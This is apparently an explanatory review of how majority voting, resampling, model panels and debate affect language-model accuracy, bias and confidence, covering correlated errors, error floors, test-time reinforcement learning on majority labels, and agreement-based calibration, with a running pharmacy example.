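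Reasoning also changed which questions the models got wrong, which complicates the comparison. On MATH-500, the smaller model had at least two wrong samples on 117 questions without reasoning and on only 25 with it. Those 25 might simply be questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions where the model gave at least two wrong samples in both modes. Nine of the ten comparisons had enough such questions, and the index rose in all nine.

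Reasoning also prevented many errors. Althoubi counted the questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right, since a vote is most likely to fail on these. They made up 36.9% of questions on average with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on. Across all the models tested, the right answer won the vote on 9.8% of these questions with reasoning and 14.4% without, but this difference could be due to chance.

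The two effects roughly cancel: on MATH-500, eight votes removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning models and other models. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others, because the reasoning models made fewer errors to begin with.

For the pharmacy, turning reasoning on would be worthwhile despite the concentrated errors, because far fewer patients would be at risk. But in a higher share of the remaining errors, most samples would agree on the wrong answer. Althoubi says this concentration explains why agreement was a poor guide in Bahuguna's experiment. That can't be the whole explanation, because Bahuguna's two models had no reasoning mode.

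### Weighting votes by confidence

Software can give more weight to samples in which the model seems more confident. Althoubi tried seven ways of doing this with eight models on the five tests, counting each mode of Qwen3 as a separate model. Six methods each used one signal, such as the probability of the answer token, the length of the reasoning or the number of hedging words like "maybe", and the seventh combined all six signals.

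After Althoubi corrected for multiple comparisons, none of the 280 combinations of method, model and test significantly beat a plain vote. Before the correction, five were statistically significant, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes chose equally good answers 98.5% of the time, and in the remaining cases the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

Bahuguna's data suggest why such weights carry so little information. Even when a sample disagreed with the most common answer, the model typically gave its chosen option odds of at least 780 million to one over the next best. Bahuguna infers that the reasoning settles on an answer before the model writes it, so the answer token only restates that conclusion. Across the whole test, right answers did come with slightly higher confidence than wrong ones, but the difference disappeared among samples for the same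 question, which are the samples a vote has to choose between.

Changing a model's settings can even reverse what a confidence signal indicates. In Althoubi's fitted formula for predicting correctness, a high answer-token probability counted in an answer's favor when the 8-billion-parameter model had reasoning off, and against it when reasoning was on. A hospital that tuned its vote weights in one reasoning setting could therefore make its votes less accurate by switching to the other. Althoubi used only eight samples per question and didn't test methods that discard low-confidence samples, so these results don't rule out every use of confidence in a vote.

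### Can more varied samples correct the error?

Raising the temperature can't correct a systematic error in a one-token answer, because temperature changes how far apart the probabilities are but keeps their order. If "no" is more likely than "yes" at one temperature, it is more likely at all of them, and a large enough vote will almost always return "no". When the model writes a chain of thought first, a new temperature can change which answer is most likely, because each answer's probability is the total over all the chains that lead to it.

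In practice, the gains are hard to find. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, ran the open model gpt-oss-120b on 50 olympiad-level problems from AIMO 3, a mathematics competition for AI systems. The system voted over up to eight attempts per problem. With one standard prompt and a temperature of 1.0, it solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 runs, with individual runs between 34 and 42. Other settings mostly had a single run each:

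| Change to the standard system | Problems solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 38 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 40 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 37 |
| Three of eight attempts use other strategies | 40 |
| Five of eight attempts use other strategies | 40 |
| Two attempts for each of four strategies | 38 |

The alternative prompts told the model to try small cases first, work backwards from the constraints, or classify the problem before solving it. All the scores fell within the standard system's usual range. A prompt that asked for code first seemed promising when it scored 41, but two repeats scored 38 and 34. Switching to the smaller gpt-oss-20b had a much larger effect, lowering the average score to 31.

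Nitarach argues that the attempts' errors were already uncorrelated, so varied prompts had no correlation to reduce, and cites 19 negative estimates of the correlation. These estimates don't support the argument, because the formula, applied to the votes on a single problem, gives −1/(n − 1) for any mixture of right and wrong among n attempts. The paper's values of −0.5 for three attempts and −0.143 for eight match this result. A simpler reading of the scores is that the other strategies were no better than the standard one, so mixing them in could not help much.

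According to figures from the competition's hosts, at least one of the model's 20 attempts was right on about 45.5 of the 50 problems. So on several problems, the model could find the right answer, but a more common wrong answer won the vote. Nitarach suggests checking candidate answers against the problem's conditions, which would add information that the vote count lacks.

Rewording the question also leaves many errors in place, even in much stronger models. Bahuguna cites a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered several rewordings of each financial question. The models were right about 90% of the time. In nearly half of their errors, they gave the same wrong answer to every version.

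Changing the order of the evidence is more promising when the order causes the error. *Self-Consistency Falls Short!* (Byerly and Khashabi, 2024) tested models on finding information in long texts. In one task, the model had to identify which of up to 30 documents contained the answer to a question. When the right document was the last of 30, all eight samples missed it in nearly 60% of cases. In one example from the paper, seven of the eight samples relied on the first document instead.

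Byerly and Khashabi varied the temperature from 0.2 to 1.8, took between 4 and 16 samples, and placed the question before the documents, after them or in both places. These changes affected overall accuracy, but it still depended on the right document's position. On multiple-choice questions about long stories, none of eight models improved significantly with a vote over eight samples, and one Llama model lost between 4 and 8 points.

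If the options are listed in a different order for each vote, a mistake that depends on position can vary from vote to vote. Foster's Gemma model, which always chose the first-listed action, would split its votes evenly if half the prompts listed the actions in reverse. The even split would show that the model had no real preference, though not which action was better. Althoubi cites a similar check by Ding on multiple-choice questions, in which shuffling the options cut the majority's accuracy from 50% to 29%. Part of the original agreement had evidently come from the position of the options.

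Shuffling the input makes a vote more accurate only if the right answer is the most common one across the orders. Suppose a patient's record contains one note about a past bleed, and the model's answer mentions the bleed only when the note appears near the beginning. If the note appears there in 30% of the shuffled orders, a majority vote will usually still omit the bleed. The answers that mention it are valuable to a pharmacist, but majority voting discards them.

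### Does resampling reduce bias against groups?

A model that treats two groups of patients differently may do so in every sample, and voting can widen or narrow the gap depending on how often the model recommends a given decision for each group. Suppose a model advises on whether to refer patients with chest pain to a specialist. For otherwise identical patients, it recommends referral in 60% of samples for men and 40% for women. A majority vote over 21 samples would refer men 83% of the time and women 17%, widening the gap from 20 percentage points to about 65.

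If the rates were instead 90% for men and 70% for women, the same vote would refer nearly all the men and 97% of the women, so the gap would almost disappear. Voting pushes each rate towards zero or 100%, and it does the most harm when one group's rate is above 50% and the other's is below. The same arithmetic applies to a model that screens job applicants or advises on bail.

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), which concerns the use of language models to represent voters, proves that if each run of a model represents every group to within a certain margin of error, the average of the runs' probabilities stays within the same margin. The paper notes that averaging need not remove the misrepresentation, particularly when all the runs err in the same direction. It also warns that the guarantee doesn't extend to majority voting. In the referral example, voting turned a moderate gap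 between the samples into a large gap between the decisions.

A more targeted method is to vote over versions of the case that differ only in the patient's group. *Bias Evaluation and Mitigation in Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question-Answering Systems* (2025) describes software that rewrites each medical question for patients of different races or genders, usually producing four to six versions. The software asks the model about each version and returns the most common answer. Patients with the same symptoms then get answers based on the same set of versions, whatever their group.

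This targets unequal treatment but doesn't ensure that patients are treated well. If the model underestimates chest pain in three of four versions, the vote applies the underestimate to everyone, including those the model would otherwise have assessed correctly. The method is also unsuitable where a patient's group matters medically. A drug that is safe for most patients may be dangerous in pregnancy, and a majority vote over male and female versions could hide that danger.

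### When majority answers become training data

Voting normally leaves the model unchanged, but in test-time reinforcement learning, which *TTRL* (2025) introduced, the model also trains on its own majority answers. It answers each question 64 times, and training rewards the outputs that match the most common answer. No one has to supply the correct answers. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems from 19.3% to 57.6%.

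The reward depends on agreement, so training reinforces the majority answer even when it is wrong. In the pharmacy example, the model overlooks the interaction in 60% of samples, so a majority vote over 64 samples would label the wrong answer as correct about 93% of the time. Training on that label makes the wrong answer more common, which makes the next majority larger. If each round multiplied the odds of the wrong answer by 1.5, its share would grow from 60% to 92% in five rounds. The share of samples containing a warning, which might have prompted someone to check, would fall from 40% to 8%.

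A rising average score can hide problems on which a model got worse. Lin and colleagues followed individual problems through training, using three models and two mathematics tests. Only 0.7% of the problems went from unsolved to solved, while the models got worse on 21.6%. Most of the average gain came from more reliable answers to problems the models could already solve. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-3B got worse on 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems and newly solved 0.2%, yet its average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%.

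Many of the MATH-500 problems that Llama ended up getting worse on or never solved didn't begin with a wrong majority. Across these problems, the right answer won about 58% of the votes early in training, but almost none by the final third. When two answers are nearly tied, the majority can change from one round to the next by chance, and a few wrong labels may be enough to make the wrong answer the lasting majority. Training can thus turn a random error into a systematic one, which an ordinary vote can't do.

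Training on majority answers is most likely to entrench errors when the model is weak and the problems are hard. Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three models after training, got worse on only 0.8% of the MATH-500 problems. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports substantial gains only where the model was already well suited to the task. A Qwen model gained 21 and 28 points in two such settings, but only 0.3 points in a setting where it started at 1.5%. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that training on majority answers cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9% on mathematics questions with up to ten options, while a related 7-billion-parameter model improved from 72.4% to 76.1%.

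Several safeguards base trust in each label on how the votes are split. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding the majority answer only when it has a large share of the votes and a clear lead over the other answers. Wang and colleagues' method updates the model more cautiously when agreement is low, and it matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 tests.

Lin and colleagues track how often the majority answer to a problem changes between rounds. While the answer is unstable, their system reduces the reward for matching it and gives a small reward to other common answers. If a contested problem later settles on one answer, the system skips many of the further updates on it. For Llama, this cut the share of problems on which performance got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%.

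These safeguards help most while the model's samples are still split between right and wrong answers. An error that the model makes in nearly every sample produces high agreement and a stable majority, so it looks like a reliable label. Wang and colleagues conclude that such errors generally can't be identified without outside information. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds such information by giving more weight to votes that pass an external check. For the pharmacy's model, the check could be a lookup in a drug-interaction database or the judgment of a pharmacist who hasn't seen the vote.

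## Do panels of different models make independent mistakes?

Resampling one model can't correct a mistake it makes in most of its samples, but a panel of different models can if enough of the others get that case right. Suppose the pharmacy asks nine models from several companies about the blood thinner and the antibiotic, and each model is right on 80% of such cases. If the models made their mistakes independently, a majority of the nine would be right 98% of the time.

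Models from different companies tend to fail on the same cases. In the experiments below, panels of nine to 17 models carried about as much information as two to four independent votes. Choosing models that make different errors helps, but usually by about one percentage point or less.

### Error correlation and the effective number of votes

Error correlation is the degree to which models are wrong on the same cases. Suppose one model is wrong on a share e₁ of the cases, another on a share e₂, and both on a share b. The correlation between their errors is

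r = (b − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

The numerator is the actual overlap in errors minus the overlap that independent errors would produce. If two models are each wrong on 20% of prescriptions and their errors are independent, they would both be wrong on 4% of prescriptions, and r would be 0. If they are wrong together on 10%, r is (0.10 − 0.04)/0.16, or about 0.38. If they are wrong on exactly the same 20%, r is 1.

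The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the correlated votes at hand. The usual formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. The share of right votes in a panel varies from case to case. For n independent votes, the variance of that share is v/n, where v is the variance of a single vote. If the votes have an average error correlation of r, the variance is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. A panel of m independent votes would have the same variance if

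m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models. The formula gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. At that correlation, five models would give 1.95 effective votes, and no panel could give more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

### The error floor

Adding votes averages out the mistakes that models make separately, but not the ones they share. The error floor is the error rate that remains however many correlated votes are added. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate it with a one-factor model, which gives each language model a hidden score on each yes-or-no question:

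score = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξ.

U is a random number that all the models share, and can represent how easy the case is for language models in general. ξ is a separate random number for each model. Both follow a standard normal distribution. A model answers wrongly when its score falls below a threshold, set so that the model is right with probability p. The latent correlation ρ determines how much of the score comes from U.

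In a very large panel, the separate parts average out. The majority is then wrong whenever the shared part, √ρ × U, falls below the threshold. The chance of this is

error floor = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. For models that are 80% accurate with a latent correlation of 0.6, Φ⁻¹(0.8) is 0.842. Dividing by √0.6 gives 1.086, and Φ(−1.086) is 13.9%. A single model errs 20% of the time, so even an unlimited number of votes would remove less than a third of the errors.

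| Accuracy of one vote | Floor at ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.0% | 9.2% | 13.9% | 17.3% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 4.9% | 7.6% |

Turkmen and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, no other way of combining the votes can get below the floor.

The latent correlation ρ describes the hidden scores, while the error correlation r describes the observed right and wrong answers. Reducing a score to "right" or "wrong" discards information, so r is smaller than ρ. A latent correlation of 0.6 produces an error correlation of about 0.37 at 80% accuracy and only 0.27 at 95% accuracy. The floor formula uses ρ, so entering 0.37 instead of 0.6 at 80% accuracy would give a floor of 8% when the true one is 13.9%.

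In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) reports that an earlier version of the analysis mistakenly used the error correlation in place of the latent correlation. For 67 models on a set of mathematics problems, the average error correlation was 0.53 and the average latent correlation was 0.78. The mistake lowered the predicted chance that all 67 models would fail on the same problem from 2.1% to 0.16%.

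### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared mistakes. It uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. When two models both got a question wrong on the first leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the second, where most questions have ten options, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

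Some of this overlap occurs because certain wrong options are more plausible than others. Whatever the cause, a vote fails whenever enough models choose the same wrong option.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. Pairs of more accurate models also did so, even after accounting for company and architecture. A hospital that assembled a panel from the best available models would therefore get fewer mistakes from each model, but when two models were both wrong, they would be more likely to give the same wrong answer.

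Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors affect job applicants. They had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and assumed that each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random for the same job, only 0.3% would get no interview. When the firms used different models, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, 75% would get none. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not every exclusion is a mistake. But if one model underrates an applicant, the other firms offer much less chance of a fair assessment than their number suggests.

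In a further simulation, each firm could hire one person, and human ratings were the measure of quality. Firms did worst when they all used the same model and best when they used the latest models from five companies. Those models were more correlated than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

Kohli's nine judges were models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such pair would be expected. All nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them.

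Some of these sentences are ambiguous, so a model that disagrees with most people isn't always wrong. But ambiguity can't explain most of the overlap in the models' errors. On the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. They were equivalent to 1.99 on a separate test with fixed answers, in which models picked the better of two responses.

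Choosing models from different companies barely reduced the correlation between their errors, which averaged about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the options and raising the temperature hardly changed the effective number of votes. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94.

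Panels of ten people had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. The comparison with model panels favors people, because Kohli simulated each human panel by drawing answers at random from the same 100 people whose majority defined the right answer.

Models can agree even when a question has no correct answer. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) gave models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Agreement between pairs of models reached 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The scale accounts for each model's overall preference for particular letters, so something in the strings must have pushed the models towards the same choice. Facts learned from shared training data can't explain this. The result doesn't show that the same tendencies cause the models' errors on real questions, where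 knowledge also matters.

### Does a panel beat its best member?

The jury theorem compares a majority with a typical voter, but someone deciding whether to pay for a panel would also compare the panel with the best single model. The table makes this comparison for Kohli's four tests and two further studies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 models on three sets of questions about images.

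| Test | Models | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 9 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Choosing an explanation (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Choosing the better response (RewardBench) | 9 | 95.5% | 92.7% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| General image questions (VQAv2) | 17 | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Reading text in images (TextVQA) | 17 | 82.9% | 85.7% |
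| Multi-step image questions (GQA) | 17 | 64.3% | 63.7% |

The vote had a clear advantage only on TextVQA, where several of the stronger models had similar accuracy and errors were less correlated than on the other two image tests. Voting should help under these conditions.

Most of the shortfall on Colombian law comes from shared errors. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Unequal accuracy explains a smaller part, because a vote counts the models equally even though their accuracy ranged from 57.7% for Command R to 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If models with these accuracies had made independent mistakes, a majority would have been right on about 99% of the questions.

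At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is weak evidence that the models collectively have the knowledge needed to answer them. The questions have four options, so if 15 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. Manrique and colleagues infer from the 98.4% figure that the models collectively have this knowledge but that voting can't recover it.

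The comparison with the best model is also slightly biased against voting, because the researchers identified that model using the same answer key they scored it with. A hospital without past cases with confirmed answers wouldn't know which model to pick. The average model in the Colombian test scored about 75%, so voting was much safer than picking a model arbitrarily.

More sophisticated ways of combining votes have recovered little of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Kohli weighted each model's vote by its accuracy, and separately tried a standard method that estimates each model's error pattern from the votes alone. Across the four tests, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent votes would have achieved. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from the panel on MNLI helped more, raising accuracy by 1.3 points, because its errors largely duplicated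 those of other judges.

More votes didn't reliably help either. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues sampled five open models 25 times each, for 125 votes per question. The yes-or-no questions covered general facts, common sense, forecasts of events after the models' training, and expert knowledge. None of the five vote-counting rules consistently beat a single sample, and none did better than chance on the forecasts. The expert set had only 35 questions and the others had 100 each, so the tests could have missed a gain of several percentage points. Voting over GPT-OSS-20B's own 25 samples did raise its accuracy from 74% to 80% on the factual questions.

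One of the rules that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tried is designed for cases where the majority is wrong. Each voter also predicts how the others will vote, and the rule selects the answer that gets more votes than predicted. Suppose the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Even voters who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect most others to say yes, so "no" gets more votes than predicted and the rule selects it. The rule needs a minority who know the right answer and expect the majority to get it wrong, which the researchers rarely found among language models. On the expert questions, the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80% of the time.

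### When every model fails

If all the models in a panel are wrong, no way of choosing among their answers can produce the right one. Chen therefore puts the maximum accuracy of any vote at 1 − β, where β is the share of cases on which every model fails. The same limit applies to software that picks one model for each question, and to any debate that ends with one of the original answers.

Average pairwise correlation can't reveal β. Consider two panels of three models, each answering 100 yes-or-no questions:

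| Number of questions | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| All three models wrong | 8 | 0 |
| Exactly two wrong | 0 | 24 |
| Exactly one wrong | 36 | 12 |
| None wrong | 56 | 64 |

In both panels, each model is wrong on 20 questions and each pair is wrong together on eight. Every pair has an error correlation of 0.25, and both panels have exactly two effective votes. But the ceiling is 92% for panel A and 100% for panel B. The majority vote is right on 92 questions in panel A and only 76 in panel B, where it does worse than a single model. Neither the effective number of votes nor the ceiling is enough to predict a vote's accuracy, which requires counting how many models fail together on real cases.

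Chen counted these failures for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Smaller groups of models took the programming and science tests.

| Test | Questions | Best single model | Every model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 330 | 83.6% | 17 (5.2%) |
| Competitive programming | 63 | 82.5% | 5 (7.9%) |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond), multiple choice | 130 | 84.6% | 0 |
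| Graduate science, written answers | 79 | 77% | 10 (12.7%) |

Even with the correct latent correlation, the one-factor model predicted that all 67 models would fail on only 2.1% of the mathematics problems. The observed rate was about 2.5 times as high. The prediction was accurate for pairs of models but got worse as the pool grew. Chen attributes the gap to a small share of questions that every model gets wrong. If that share is π, and each model errs independently with probability α on the other questions, then all m models fail together at a rate of π + (1 − π)αᵐ. As models are added, this rate quickly approaches π.

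Turkmen and colleagues, by contrast, found that a similar statistical model closely matched the number of simultaneous errors. They used only 12 models and yes-or-no medical questions, so the two findings are compatible. Chen's estimates also rest on few failures, and faulty questions may have caused some of them. Among the ten hardest questions in the Colombian test, two were about a document the models hadn't received, and one had a misprinted answer option.

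The written science questions are the same as 79 of the multiple-choice ones, with the options removed. At least one model got each question right in multiple-choice form, but all the models failed on ten of them in written form. Average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. With dozens of models and four options, someone will nearly always pick the right letter, if only by luck, so multiple-choice tests can overstate how well the models in a panel make up for each other's mistakes. A panel of language models graded the written answers, which adds some uncertainty. For the pharmacy, a test that lists four possible doses would be a poor measure of how often all the models fail when they have to supply the dose themselves.

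On MATH-500, perfect selection among the 67 models would have beaten the best one by 11 points, but software can't necessarily achieve that gain. Chen tried to predict which of 15 models would be right on each question in an easier mix of tests, and gained almost nothing. When GPT-5 mini chose from descriptions of each model's strengths, it picked the overall best model every time.

### Choosing models that fail differently

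Mixing models without regard to quality is the simplest way to seek diversity, but it usually backfires. Chen formed all 455 possible panels of three from 15 models. On the harder questions, the majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the panel's best member, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

Mixing models worked better when the models were of similar quality. Chen took six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% and compared panels of three different models with three samples from the best model. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between samples from the same model. The mixed panels were 2.7 points more accurate on average. On MATH-500, where different models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

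Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation often helps so little. Rearranging the formula for r gives the share of cases on which two models are both wrong:

b = e₁e₂ + r√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

If two models each err on 20% of cases, lowering the correlation between their errors (r) from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the share of cases both get wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping r at 0.36 but reducing each model's error rate to 16% cuts that share to 7.4%. Choosing slightly more accurate models can therefore reduce shared errors more than choosing models whose errors are less correlated.

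Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open models that judged whether claims were true, using simple classifiers to read the judgments from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

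They also propose a check that needs no answer key. The pharmacy could ask two models whether a pair of drugs is safe together and, separately, whether it is dangerous. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error, whether or not the pair is safe. The check misses shared errors when each model's two answers are consistent but wrong. In the experiments, it caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers.

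Panel selection works better when it is based on accuracy and overlap together. Turkmen and colleagues build a panel one model at a time, each time adding the model whose answers provide the most information about the right answer beyond what the panel already provides. Accurate but redundant models score low, as do different but unreliable ones. On yes-or-no versions of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, a panel of the five most accurate models included four from OpenAI and had an error rate of 17.0%. Their method chose two OpenAI models and three from other companies, and had an error rate of 16.3%. A rule that only rewarded accuracy and penalized similar answers added weak models early, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%.

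The gain over simpler selection was 0.7 points, and GPT-5-chat alone erred on about 16.9% of questions. The method also needs many cases with known answers. Turkmen and colleagues used 80% of the questions to choose the panel and to learn which answer each pattern of votes indicated. The panel then decided by these learned patterns, not by a simple majority.

Another approach gives each family of related models one vote. In Bugaud's panel, the Qwen2.5 family had five of the 17 votes. On VQAv2, errors had a correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. Across the three tests, the whole panel was worth only 2.5 to 3.6 independent votes. On 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions, the best model was right but a vote weighted by accuracy was wrong. Giving each family one vote recovered 18% to 26% of the available score on those questions.

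Giving each model family an equal vote also introduced new errors elsewhere. Overall accuracy fell by 0.1 points on VQAv2 and 0.6 on TextVQA, and rose by 0.2 on GQA. On TextVQA, two families contained models that were right less than half the time, while the Qwen2.5 models were among the best, so equal votes gave worse models more influence. Bugaud gained 0.2 to 0.3 points on all three tests by reducing the weight of large families only partly and giving more weight to families with a strong member. A trained program that scored each candidate answer gained 0.6 to 2.5 points, but it again needed questions with known answers.

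Tieman and Markou avoid that requirement in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a file compressor could shrink two models' responses together. Compressors exploit repeated patterns, so responses with a similar structure take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. To remove the effect of length and character frequencies, they compared the result with the one they got after shuffling the characters in the same responses.

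They then ranked all 501,942 possible panels of five models by this kind of diversity, and compared the top 200 with panels of similar accuracy on ten unrelated tests. Under majority vote, the diverse panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, and the comparison panels gave 12.7. Right answers rose from 71.6 to 72.4, and the remaining questions had no majority. Selecting panels whose responses differed in meaning removed fewer errors. Removing one wrong answer in ten is useful when the panel already exists and the selection takes little effort. But the comparison is with other panels, so it doesn't show that a diverse panel beats the best single model.

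### How debate removes independence

Letting the models read one another's answers before they vote can remove any independence the panel has. Suppose three models are each right 70% of the time, independently. A majority of them is right 78.4% of the time, and all three are wrong 2.7% of the time. If they then discuss the case and all adopt the answer of one model chosen at random, each is still right 70% of the time, but so is the majority, and all three are wrong 30% of the time.

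Real debates are less extreme, because models can also persuade one another with good arguments. But *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* points out that the correlation between models can change even when their expected accuracy doesn't, as in the proof by Choi and colleagues. Batra and colleagues measured such a change in three copies of a model that debated for twelve rounds on questions where they had initially disagreed. The effective number of votes fell as the debate went on.

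In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), one round of debate almost eliminated disagreement among seven judges evaluating candidate solutions. The judges were unanimous on only 25% of the solutions before each saw the other six verdicts and short extracts of their reasoning. The researchers also replaced one judge's vote at a time with a verdict from running the solution. Before the debate, this changed the panel's decision in eight of 2,037 trials, correcting it each time. After the debate, it never changed the decision, and only two cases were still close enough for a single vote to tip the majority.

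## Does agreement show how certain an answer is?

In most experiments, right answers get a larger share of the votes than wrong ones, so agreement carries some information about whether an answer is right. But the share isn't the probability that the answer is right, even when software displays it as a confidence score. An answer given by seven of eight samples doesn't necessarily have a seven-in-eight chance of being right. The share is least informative for models whose samples nearly always agree.

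### From "most samples agree" to "probably right"

Suppose the pharmacy's model handles 1,000 prescriptions. On 850 it gives the right answer in 95% of samples, on 100 it is evenly split, and on 50 it gives the wrong answer in 95% of samples. If the software takes eight samples and accepts an answer only when at least seven agree, it accepts about 856 answers, of which 51 are wrong. About 47 of those errors come from the 50 prescriptions that the model consistently gets wrong, because the threshold filters out nearly all the evenly split cases but almost none of the consistent errors. The reliability of a near-unanimous vote therefore depends on how common consistent errors are, which can't be determined from the votes.

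Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) show in *The Illusion of Certainty* that agreement can indicate how certain an answer is only when the question has a single right answer. In that case, disagreement is firm evidence of doubt, because if the model gives no answer a probability above 40%, the right answer can't have one either. Agreement is weaker evidence of certainty. If the model gives its leading answer a probability of 95%, either that answer is right or the right answer has a probability of at most 5%.

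Ruling out the bad case takes a further condition, which is that the model performs well on average. Let L be the model's average loss, meaning the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to the right answer. Suppose that on a share s of questions the leading answer has a probability of at least γ. Each wrong answer among these adds at least −ln(1 − γ) to the total loss, so the share of them that are wrong is at most

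L / (s × −ln(1 − γ)).

With γ = 95% and s = 80%, a model with an average loss L of 0.3 is wrong on at most 12.5% of its confident answers. If L is 1.5, the limit rises to 63%, which gives little assurance. Calculating L requires questions with known answers, so the theoretical case for trusting agreement still depends on testing the model.

### Calibration and AUROC

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. For example, 80% of the answers with a score of 80% should be right.

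AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking instead. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score that ranks answers no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. Suppose three right answers got 8, 7 and 6 votes out of eight, and two wrong answers got 8 and 5. Of the six possible pairs, the right answer has more votes in three and ties in one, so the AUROC is 3.5/6, or 0.58.

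A score can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. Halving every score from a calibrated model would make the scores too low but leave the AUROC unchanged. A pharmacist needs a good ranking to decide which prescriptions to check first, but needs the actual chance of error to decide whether to release a particular drug.

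### Agreement ranks answers better than chance

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compares agreement with accuracy across 36 combinations of models and question sets and finds that agreement tracks accuracy. But it cautions that agreement is "not a correctness probability".

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agreement ranks correct answers above wrong ones. It tests three open reasoning models on 17 sets of questions and also asks each model to state its confidence as a number. The table gives the average AUROC.

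| Subject | Agreement, 8 samples | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Both signals, 2 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.794 | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.842 |
| Science, health and economics | 0.755 | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.802 |
| Humanities, law and business | 0.713 | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.749 |

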